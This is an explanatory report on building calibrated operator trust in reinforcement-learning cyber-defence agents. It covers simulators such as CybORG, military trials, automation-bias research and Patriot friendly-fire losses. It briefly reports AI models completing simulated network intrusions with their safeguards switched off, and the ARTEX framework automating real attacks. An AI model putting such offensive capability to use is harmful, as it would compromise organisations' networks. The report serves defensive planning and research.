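# Human-machine teaming for autonomous defensive systems: how operators should help build trust in reinforcement learning agents

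## What defensive agents do and why operators' trust matters

In human-machine teaming, people share a task with software they know well enough to rely on sensibly. In military and network defence, the software is often an agent, a program that observes a system and chooses actions by itself. An agent may block an intruder's connections or fly an aircraft beside a human pilot. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The operator, who supervises, directs or works beside the agent, has to judge when to leave it alone and when to overrule it. This is difficult because nobody wrote down the rules an RL agent follows, and an attack may leave only minutes to decide.

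### One alert, four responses

Suppose a monitoring tool at a military supply depot alerts the night-shift analyst that a file server has begun connecting to dozens of neighbouring machines. An intruder mapping the network would produce that pattern, but so would a misconfigured backup job. With only the alert and some logs, the analyst cannot be sure which it is.

The analyst could keep monitoring, which does no harm if the backup job is the cause but gives an intruder more time if it is not. Removing malware means finding and stopping the malicious process. This barely disturbs the depot's staff, but an intruder who already has administrator rights may well remain. Isolating the server cuts its connections, which keeps the intruder from moving to other machines but also prevents staff from reaching their files. Restoring the server from a clean copy is the most thorough option and usually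 the most disruptive, since the server is down while the copy loads and recent work may be lost.

A mistake in either direction is harmful. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, warns that in hospitals, industrial plants and public services "the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack itself." People therefore hesitate, with some reason. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert arrives in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A defensive agent could make that decision at once, but whether anyone should let it depends on how it decides.

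### How a reinforcement learning agent chooses

An RL agent works in steps. It receives an observation, such as the latest alerts and the known state of each machine, and picks an action. During training a simulator then returns a reward, a single number, which in cyber defence is often a penalty for harm done since the previous step. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns an observation into probabilities over the possible actions. Faced with the depot's alert, a policy might put 0.6 on removing the process, 0.3 on isolating the server and the remaining 0.1 on everything else. Over many simulated attacks, training shifts those probabilities so as to raise the expected value of

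r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The defender in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) has a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty a hundred steps away weighs about 37% as much as the same penalty now. With that setting an agent can learn to accept a small loss, say an isolated server, to prevent a larger one later. People choose what the reward counts as a loss, and the agent learns their mistakes along with their intentions.

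The agent sees alerts, some of them false, rather than the true state of the network, and it misses whatever the sensors miss. Researchers call this partial observability, and it limits any defender, human or artificial. If the backup job and the intruder produce the same observations, the policy must give each action the same probability in both cases. An agent that keeps a record of earlier steps can sometimes tell them apart, but even the best possible policy will occasionally isolate a healthy server. A single action, whether wrong or lucky, is therefore weak evidence of how good the agent is.

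Most automated response today runs on playbooks, which are rules that people write in advance. One rule might isolate any machine that contacts more than fifty neighbours in a minute, unless it is on the list of backup servers. An analyst can read that rule, predict what it will do and notice if a new backup server is missing from the list. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025), argues that playbooks struggle to scale and to take account of the mission or the context. A learned policy can respond to context, but an analyst can't read it the way they read a rule. The October 2026 defender described above is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, which is small by current standards. The connections between those two layers alone hold 65,536 adjustable numbers, set by 500,000 steps of practice against scripted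 attackers, and no single number corresponds to a rule about backup servers.

Engineers can feed such a network any observation they like and read off the probabilities, so it is not a mystery in every sense. What they cannot do is try every observation, and a small change in the alerts may switch the favoured action. Where the alerts resemble nothing in training, past performance is a poor guide. (A playbook with several hundred interacting rules can surprise its owners too, though they can at least trace the surprise to a line of text.)

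### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

Defensive agents learn by trial and error, which would be reckless on a live network, so they train in simulators. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), the simulator CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym) has become the standard benchmark for this research. It is the basis of the CAGE challenges, a competition series from The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Entrants submit "blue" defenders, and the organisers score them against "red" attackers. The scenarios have grown from defending a small network to CAGE 4, in which several agents defend an enterprise together.

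*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes CAGE 4, in which five blue agents share the defence of a headquarters and two deployed networks. Each agent sees only its own part. The attacker starts in a contractor's network. Simulated "green" users go about their work and occasionally fall for a phishing message, which lets the attacker in somewhere new. The zones that may communicate change over the mission's three phases, so traffic allowed in one phase may be forbidden in the next. At each step, a blue agent can send the others a message of just eight bits.

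Its menu of actions is close to the analyst's at the depot:

| Action in CAGE 4 | What the defender does |
|---|---|
| Monitor, Analyse | Watches for suspicious activity or examines a machine more closely |
| DeployDecoy | Sets up a false service to attract the attacker |
| Remove | Stops malicious processes on a machine |
| Restore | Returns a machine to a clean state, taking it out of use for a while |
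| BlockTrafficZone, AllowTrafficZone | Cuts or reopens traffic between zones |

The defenders share one score, and they lose points when users cannot work, whether an attacker disabled the service or a defender did so by blocking or restoring it, so the game includes the depot's dilemma. However, because the score is a running total, an operator cannot tell from it whether an agent lost its points in one disastrous outage or in hundreds of trivial ones. Researchers have begun to question the score itself. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026) audits the benchmark, its reference defenders and the tables of results that others have built on them.

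### What defenders have done outside the simulator

The largest public body of evidence on more realistic systems comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British programme that ran from March 2022 to March 2025. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, funded it, and Frazer-Nash led the research on concepts. Its aims were to build demonstrators that respond to and recover from attacks on military systems, where there may be no skilled defender within reach, and to learn where machine learning falls short at this task.

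One of its agents, the Virtual Incident Response Analyst, was meant to contain an attack, or recommend to a non-expert how to contain it, to allow time for a proper repair. The team put it on a physical test bed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops, and ran real attacks against the test bed. When the attacker set up a channel for remote control, the agent blocked only that destination on the protocol and port in use. When the same machine began scanning the network, the agent applied an extended block. The researchers, who had developed the agent themselves, judged these responses comparable to a human defender's. The result is encouraging but covers only a handful of attack stages. Frazer-Nash later reported what it describes as a world-first demonstration on a representative military industrial control system.

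Other ARCD results come from simulation. In a model of a ship's control system, teams of agents found winning strategies more than 95% of the time even when they received only 75% of the alerts, while single agents rarely won. In a simple denial-of-service scenario, an RL agent beat a rule-based defender in only about half the cases. The team had built that defender with an expert who had more than ten years' experience. The more persuasive result is that the RL agent adapted to an accidental misconfiguration of the network, which the rule-based defender missed.

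The most obvious limitation was network size. As of 2024, the largest network ARCD's trained defenders had successfully protected contained around twenty machines, while a real one may have thousands. In an early sign of progress, agents trained on nine machines won 88.4% of their games on a network of fifty. The researchers called that figure indicative, and it also came from simulation, where agents generally do better than on the systems they are meant for.

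Castro and colleagues have since put language models into CAGE 4 alongside KEEP, a strong RL entry from the competition. KEEP scored better than a team made up entirely of language models, and RL agents completed a run in 45 seconds, while the fastest language model took 78 minutes. The comparison calls for some caution because each condition had only two games, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the prompts deliberately left out the scoring rules that RL agents are trained on. The speed gap also looks less decisive when compared with human speed, since 78 minutes spread over five agents and hundreds of steps is a second or two per decision.

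In return, the language models stated a reason for each action, which an operator can read. That reason can still rest on a misunderstanding, as when the model took Remove to mean disconnecting the machine until the researchers defined it in the prompt. Current work tends to combine the two techniques. *Ask the Expert* (2026), for example, uses a language model to guide an RL defender, and researchers were still training plain RL defenders in CybORG in October 2026. On the public evidence, language models are being used alongside RL in defence and have not replaced it, although a comparison with models from 2024 reveals very little about what those of late 2026 could do. Governments are planning for defensive agents of some kind regardless. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) foresees blue agents that defend in real time, under a scheme called Cyber Shield. Infosecurity Magazine's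 *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports a £60 million investment in the scheme's first phase.

### How capable automated attackers are

Language models are clearly the dominant agents for attack. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models could pass a much harder AISI test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes that test as a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of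 its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The models began with a connection to the network and no login details. Their task was to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research section. They received no further guidance, and they devised new techniques as they went. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the conditions that made this easier than a real intrusion:

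- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, along with a Windows feature that protects stored credentials.
- A router error let the models reach protected internal services that they should have had to fight their way to.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI responded to the attack.

That last condition matters most here, because Zero Energy measures what an attacker can do to a well-built network that nobody is actively defending. The NCSC's Peter Haigh has said that it provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to intervene, but it cost only $168, so an attacker could afford to try many networks at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*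 reports that Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided, and that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Real attacks show how quickly intrusions can happen, even with less advanced tools. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models carry out an intrusion from reconnaissance to theft. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At "Machine Speed"* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in under three hours. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, which covers the same alert, reports that the attackers' copies of ARTEX that analysts examined ran mostly on Chinese models, which are relatively cheap. If operators deliberate for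 an hour over one server, they use up a third of those three hours, and a team facing several such intrusions at once does not have an hour for each.

In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) asks organisations to name people who may carry out containment actions that the organisation has approved and tested beforehand. This advice stops well short of handing the decision to an agent. People still act, but they make much of the decision before the attack. An organisation that gives an agent permission to act also decides in advance, but goes further by letting the agent act in place of a person.

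### Trust, reliance and the operator's place in the loop

When ARCD's researchers presented their results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, they wrote that nobody could build trust in an RL defender for safety-critical military use without involving people. This was a judgement about what the work needed next, because their experiments had so far concentrated on agents working alone. Frazer-Nash reports that by the end of the programme, the researchers had built teaming prototypes and evaluated them with military users to explore how different degrees of autonomy might help build trust.

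The phrase "building trust" can mislead if it suggests that more trust is always better. The usual definition, from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), is that trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Operators of defensive agents face both. Reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting the agent's choice, delegating to it or leaving it to run. Trust and reliance often don't match. An analyst with forty alerts waiting may distrust the agent and approve everything it proposes, while a colleague who thinks highly of it rechecks every action because the unit's procedures require it.

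Lee and See's aim is calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the agent is for each kind of action and situation. For example, an agent might be right 98% of the time when it blocks a single connection and 70% of the time when it restores a server. An operator who feels 90% sure of both actions has too little trust in the blocks and far too much in the restorations. The likely results are under-reliance, or rejecting the agent's output when it is right, and over-reliance, or accepting it when it is wrong. A campaign to raise this operator's trust would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

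The harm from poorly calibrated trust depends on the operator's role. An operator in the loop must approve each of the agent's actions. Too little trust delays those actions, while too much leads the operator to approve them without scrutiny. An operator on the loop can intervene while the agent acts, but this helps only if the operator can notice and stop a mistake before it causes damage. An operator out of the loop takes no part in individual decisions.

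One agent can work under all three arrangements in the same night. The depot might let it block a single connection without asking, isolate an office computer while the analyst watches, and restore the file server only with the analyst's approval. For the blocked connection, whoever gave the agent permission needs to have trusted it accurately, perhaps months earlier and with no alert on the screen.

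## Know how people rely on automated aids

Psychologists were studying how people rely on automated aids long before anyone trained a defensive agent. In their experiments, volunteers watched gauges, checked a computer's reading of photographs or bet money on a formula's forecasts. These aids are much simpler than an RL agent, but people repeatedly make the same few mistakes with them, and an organisation about to give an agent some authority should expect the same mistakes.

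Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor poorly or decide badly. Disuse is neglecting an aid that would help, which they attribute mostly to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without considering the job this leaves for the operator. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an operator who relies on an aid too much or too little may be reacting to a designer's or manager's decision. Parasuraman and Riley add that people differ so widely that it is hard to predict how any one of them will use an aid.

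### Following an aid without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other evidence. It leads to omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which the operator acts on bad advice that other evidence contradicts.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes the best-known experiment, usually cited as Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and responded whenever a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events,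 the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events on which the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid caught about 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it caught 97% of them. (The report's discussion puts the first figure at 65%, which does not match its own averages.) The gap in missed events is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

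Even so, the aid improved the total score, because it helped on 88 ordinary events and did harm on a dozen unusual ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious the errors on unusual events are. For the analyst at the depot, those events may be intrusions, while the ordinary ones are backup jobs.

On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so a questionnaire about trust would have suggested that they relied on it too little, when in fact they relied on it too much. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors.

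Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member, instructing students that they must verify what the aid told them, and showing the word "Verify" beside every message made no detectable difference. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Because the second crew member also had 75 multiplication problems to do, the study is weaker evidence about a second person whose only job is to watch than about a second analyst with their own queue.

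In another of Skitka's experiments, 70 students read about an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other engine was failing. The students were told how reliable each source was, and they generally chose the more reliable one, with no overall preference for the computer. This suggests that people who follow bad advice often haven't looked at the contrary evidence, rather than having looked and dismissed it. However, the students weren't operating a joystick or working under time pressure, and real operators have many other things to attend to.

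In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that people become complacent, meaning they check an aid less, when they have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with monitoring for attention. This affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not overcome it. Some reduction in checking is reasonable. An analyst with forty alerts waiting has good reason to spend less time on a dependable aid's output than on everything else. The problem is that checking less becomes a habit during the long stretch when the aid is right.

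Recent work with AI suggestions supports this. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Participants let more of the AI's errors through when they had to supply a correction for every figure they flagged. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts did. An approval screen that requires one click to agree but a written justification to disagree would probably lead a tired analyst to let more errors through too.

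### Losing trust after a visible mistake

People can also give up on a good aid too early. In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students at first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even aids that outperformed them, unless the researchers had told them why an aid might err.

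Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, measured this reaction with money at stake. In their first experiment, 361 people and a statistical model used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done on their course. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the true results, some saw only their own record, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

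The model was the better choice in every group, yet people who had seen its forecasts were much less likely to choose it. The correlation between having watched both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38, calculated from the published test statistics. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People made larger errors than the model, but this had little effect on their confidence in themselves.

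The effect was much smaller when 1,036 people recruited online ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Their errors were nearly twice the model's, and the same correlation was only about 0.15. Because the task and the participants also changed, this doesn't establish that a large enough advantage overcomes the aversion. Across all five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet as a group they were among the least likely to choose it.

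Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves, though they note that comparing across experiments calls for caution. They suggest that the aversion is stronger in people whose judgement the algorithm might replace, and an analyst working beside a defensive agent is in that position. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is useful but easy to abuse, because a token adjustment may persuade operators to use an agent without helping them tell when it is wrong.

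Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the 2015 paper is about what people do after they see an algorithm err, though other researchers often cite it as a measure of how often people use algorithms. It therefore doesn't show that people generally dislike algorithms. In the 2019 experiments, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

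In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a security decision on a far broader sample, giving 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If the same pattern holds for network defenders, a half-day introduction to AI could leave them more prone to over-reliance than no introduction at all. It is far from certain that it does, because the participants were members of the public who answered a survey and had no mission to protect.

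These experiments suggest that when a unit first receives an agent, operators may trust it more than is warranted, then lose too much trust after one conspicuous error. An RL agent makes this more likely because everyone at the depot will notice when it isolates a healthy server, while nobody sees the intrusions it prevents by isolating a server early.

### False alarms and misses

An aid that detects threats can sound a false alarm or miss a real threat, and designers can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. Parasuraman and Riley argue that false alarms often become excessive because designers ignore the base rate, which is how common the threat is.

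In network defence, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 suspicious events are attacks, and a detector catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless events. It classifies about 99% of events correctly, but it raises about 100 false alarms for every 9 correct ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. An analyst who learns from experience to ignore this detector is responding sensibly.

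False alarms make people slower or less willing to act when the aid sounds, which researchers call lower compliance. After misses, people are less willing to relax when the aid is silent. Researchers call this lower reliance, using the word more narrowly than usual. Until recently it was unclear how much of this came from the errors themselves and how much from false alarms being easier to notice than silence.

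In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants monitor drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss collisions or to give false warnings. The two kinds of error were made equally noticeable. Participants still showed the familiar pattern of complying more with warnings from the aid that missed collisions and relying more on the silence of the aid that gave false warnings. Their trust ratings fell by similar amounts in both cases, so a trust score alone could not have shown whether an aid had reduced compliance with its warnings or reliance on its silence.

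A defensive agent can err in more ways than an alarm. It may act on a harmless event, fail to act on an intruder, or recognise the intruder but choose a poor response, such as removing one process when the whole machine needs restoring. The alarm experiments offer little guidance on that last mistake. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, is more relevant because it separates wrong advice from missing advice when an aid first fails after a run of correct performance. Wrong advice is harder for an operator to notice because it looks like the correct advice that came before it.

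### How unreliable an aid can be before it stops helping

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 20 studies of diagnostic aids in 2007 and found that people performed better as the aids became more reliable. At about 70% reliability, people did as well with the aid as without it, and below that they did worse.

According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people depend less on an aid as it becomes less reliable, but below about 75% reliability they may keep using it when they would do better to ignore it. A busy person may prefer mediocre help to doing the whole check alone.

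The popular rule of thumb that an aid is useful if it is at least 70 per cent reliable deserves some suspicion. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, a study of aids for spotting military targets, found that the threshold varied substantially with the outcome measured. Properties of the aid also affected people's performance more than their reports of trust and workload, so people may not have realised that their performance was changing. For a defensive agent, the acceptable error rate also depends on the action. An agent that wrongly restores a server three times in ten would be intolerable, while one that examines a harmless machine that often might still be useful.

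Good aids raise the reverse problem, because people tend to waste them. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* compared human-machine teams with mathematical models of how well two sources of information can combine. The aid had a sensitivity, written d′, of 3. This measures how far apart signals and harmless events lie on the detector's internal scale, in standard deviations. A detector that favours neither answer is correct with probability

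Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d′ of 3 therefore gives about 93% accuracy, and the 75% level corresponds to a d′ of 1.35. The aid also stated how certain it was, and the teams still performed almost as badly as the least efficient model predicted. Pairs of people made considerably better use of each other.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on a wide range of tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

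This result suggests that if an agent is better than analysts at deciding when to block a connection, asking an analyst to approve each block may make the decisions worse as well as slower. However, an analyst who spoils a few routine decisions but stops one disastrous shutdown might lower the average accuracy and still be worth having. An experiment that counts every error equally would not measure that benefit.

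### What more automation does to the operator

Automation can take over gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out. An aid that does more of these things, or does them more independently, has a higher degree of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combines 18 experiments to examine how human performance changes as the degree of automation rises.

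With more automation, people's routine performance improved and their workload tended to fall, but they understood less of what the system was doing and coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely where the automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing actions. Even an RL defender that only makes recommendations is past that point, because its policy outputs actions. It does not produce a diagnosis unless engineers add one.

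At the depot, an analyst who investigates every alert learns which machines normally communicate with each other and what normal overnight activity looks like. After six months of watching an agent do this work, the same analyst will have had less practice, and may have to take over during an attack the agent can't handle.

Eighteen experiments is a small number for a general law, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such data to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways, so researchers should develop design principles from observation in realistic settings. That is a fair criticism of applying the result mechanically to a military network, but it gives no reason to assume that operators of complex systems are immune to the effect. An organisation can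 check by making the agent fail in an exercise and timing the recovery.

### One unreliable drone among several

CAGE 4, described earlier, has five agents defending one network. If one of them makes a bad mistake, an operator may also trust the other four less, even if they are reliable. Researchers call this a pull-down effect.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports an experiment in which 161 students supervised four drones. The drones flew themselves to targets, and software labelled each target as enemy or friendly. Students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds before answering, or accept the label without looking. For some students all four drones were always correct, while for others one drone was correct only 70% of the time. Half the students learned the accuracy rates in advance and received feedback after each answer.

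Students without this information trusted and checked all four drones about equally, even when one was faulty. Those with the information correctly rated the faulty drone lower, but their performance improved much less than their ratings did. Shaw concludes that trust can spread across a whole system and that perfect knowledge of performance may not prevent it. A simpler explanation for some of this is that students who received no feedback may never have worked out which drone was at fault.

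*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* (Dolan, 2024) describes how Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested whether one unreliable drone reduces pilots' trust in the others. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. They monitored four drones, reported odd behaviour and selected one drone for a strike. In four of the scenarios, one drone made errors. The unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities made no apparent difference.

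This result contradicts the common warning that one bad drone spoils trust in a swarm, and it comes from people who might actually use a swarm. But with only thirteen pilots, a simple within-person comparison would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, although repeated observations of each pilot help somewhat. The pilots were also told to look for errors, which must have made the faulty drone easier to identify. Lyons told Dolan that other researchers need to replicate the result in other settings.

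Both studies treat it as a mistake to let trust in one drone affect trust in the others, because the experimenters had made the other drones reliable. RL agents may not be. Five defenders that run copies of one policy share its blind spots, so a serious error by one is good evidence against the reliability of the rest. If a broken sensor on one part of the network caused the error, it is hardly evidence against them. Operators can tell these cases apart only if somebody tells them which agents share a policy and what caused the error.

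### How far the results apply to defensive agents

Most of these volunteers were students or members of the public who spent an hour or less with an unfamiliar aid, which is typical of the field. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review of 76 studies of people teamed with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited bearing on real work. Professionals have more knowledge and more to lose, but expertise can help or hinder their use of an aid. It may have helped Lyons's pilots to judge each drone separately, while it led Logg's forecasters to ignore good advice. Crews of the Patriot missile system and the warship USS Vincennes provide evidence from real operations, though without control groups.

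The aids' fixed error rates are a more serious limitation. Skitka's aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, and its errors came at random, so a student's experience in one flight was a fair guide to the next. An RL agent's errors are more likely to cluster in situations unlike its training. For example, an agent that handled 980 routine events with 99.5% accuracy and 20 unfamiliar ones with 25% accuracy would be 98% accurate overall. An operator who had learned that figure from months of experience would be right about the average but would dangerously overestimate the agent's accuracy against a new kind of attack.

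Analysts may also get less feedback than Dietvorst's participants, who saw the true answer after every practice forecast. An analyst who approves isolating a server may never find out whether an intruder was on it, and one who approves doing nothing may find out months later. Without prompt feedback, operators may keep their first impression of an agent, good or bad, for much longer than laboratory volunteers do. The experiments described here were too short to show whether this happens.

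None of the experiments had an adversary either. The researchers scheduled the errors in advance, but a real attacker could read the findings and exploit the habits they describe. If analysts tend to disregard an agent that raises too many false alarms, an intruder could set off harmless alerts for a week before the real attack. An intruder could also look for the conditions in which the agent chooses badly, knowing that analysts approve everything it proposes.

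## Learn from crews of automated air and missile defences

Air and missile defences have a long operational record, which autonomous cyber defenders lack. Since the 1980s, software in these defences has tracked and classified objects in the sky and, in some modes, launched missiles unless an operator objected. The crews are professionals who come under real attack, unlike most volunteers in laboratory studies. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, the military investigates, so there are public accounts of what the software reported, what people believed and how long they had to decide.

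### How Patriot came to fire by default

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the launch, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is only on the loop.

John Hawley worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recounts that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun.

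When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile intercepts happen too fast for a person to control each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came home confident in automatic mode. Hawley warned against this confidence in a 1992 paper. The paper was not published until 2005, so outsiders cannot easily check how much he foresaw, though he reports that one of the Army's investigators told him he had predicted everything.

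### Two aircraft lost in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries defended against ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how a Patriot missile crew shot down the aircraft as it descended towards its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, killing both men aboard. A symbol on the crew's radar indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a signal that a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

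The crew had complied with the rules of engagement. The RAF's board of inquiry found a long list of contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the kinds Iraq might have, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.
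- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of who was flying where.
- Crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had little practice at spotting false alarms.

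The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Ministry does not name the battery's mode, but it describes the crew deciding to launch. A person therefore approved the shot, but had almost no information other than the software's wrong classification.

After this loss, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready. About ten days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searches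 for its own target in the final stage of flight. With no missile there, it found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight. The commanders' precaution had also changed the effect of a routine order, and nobody had made sure that the person giving the order knew about the change.

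### A very low error rate and a very bad one

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period.

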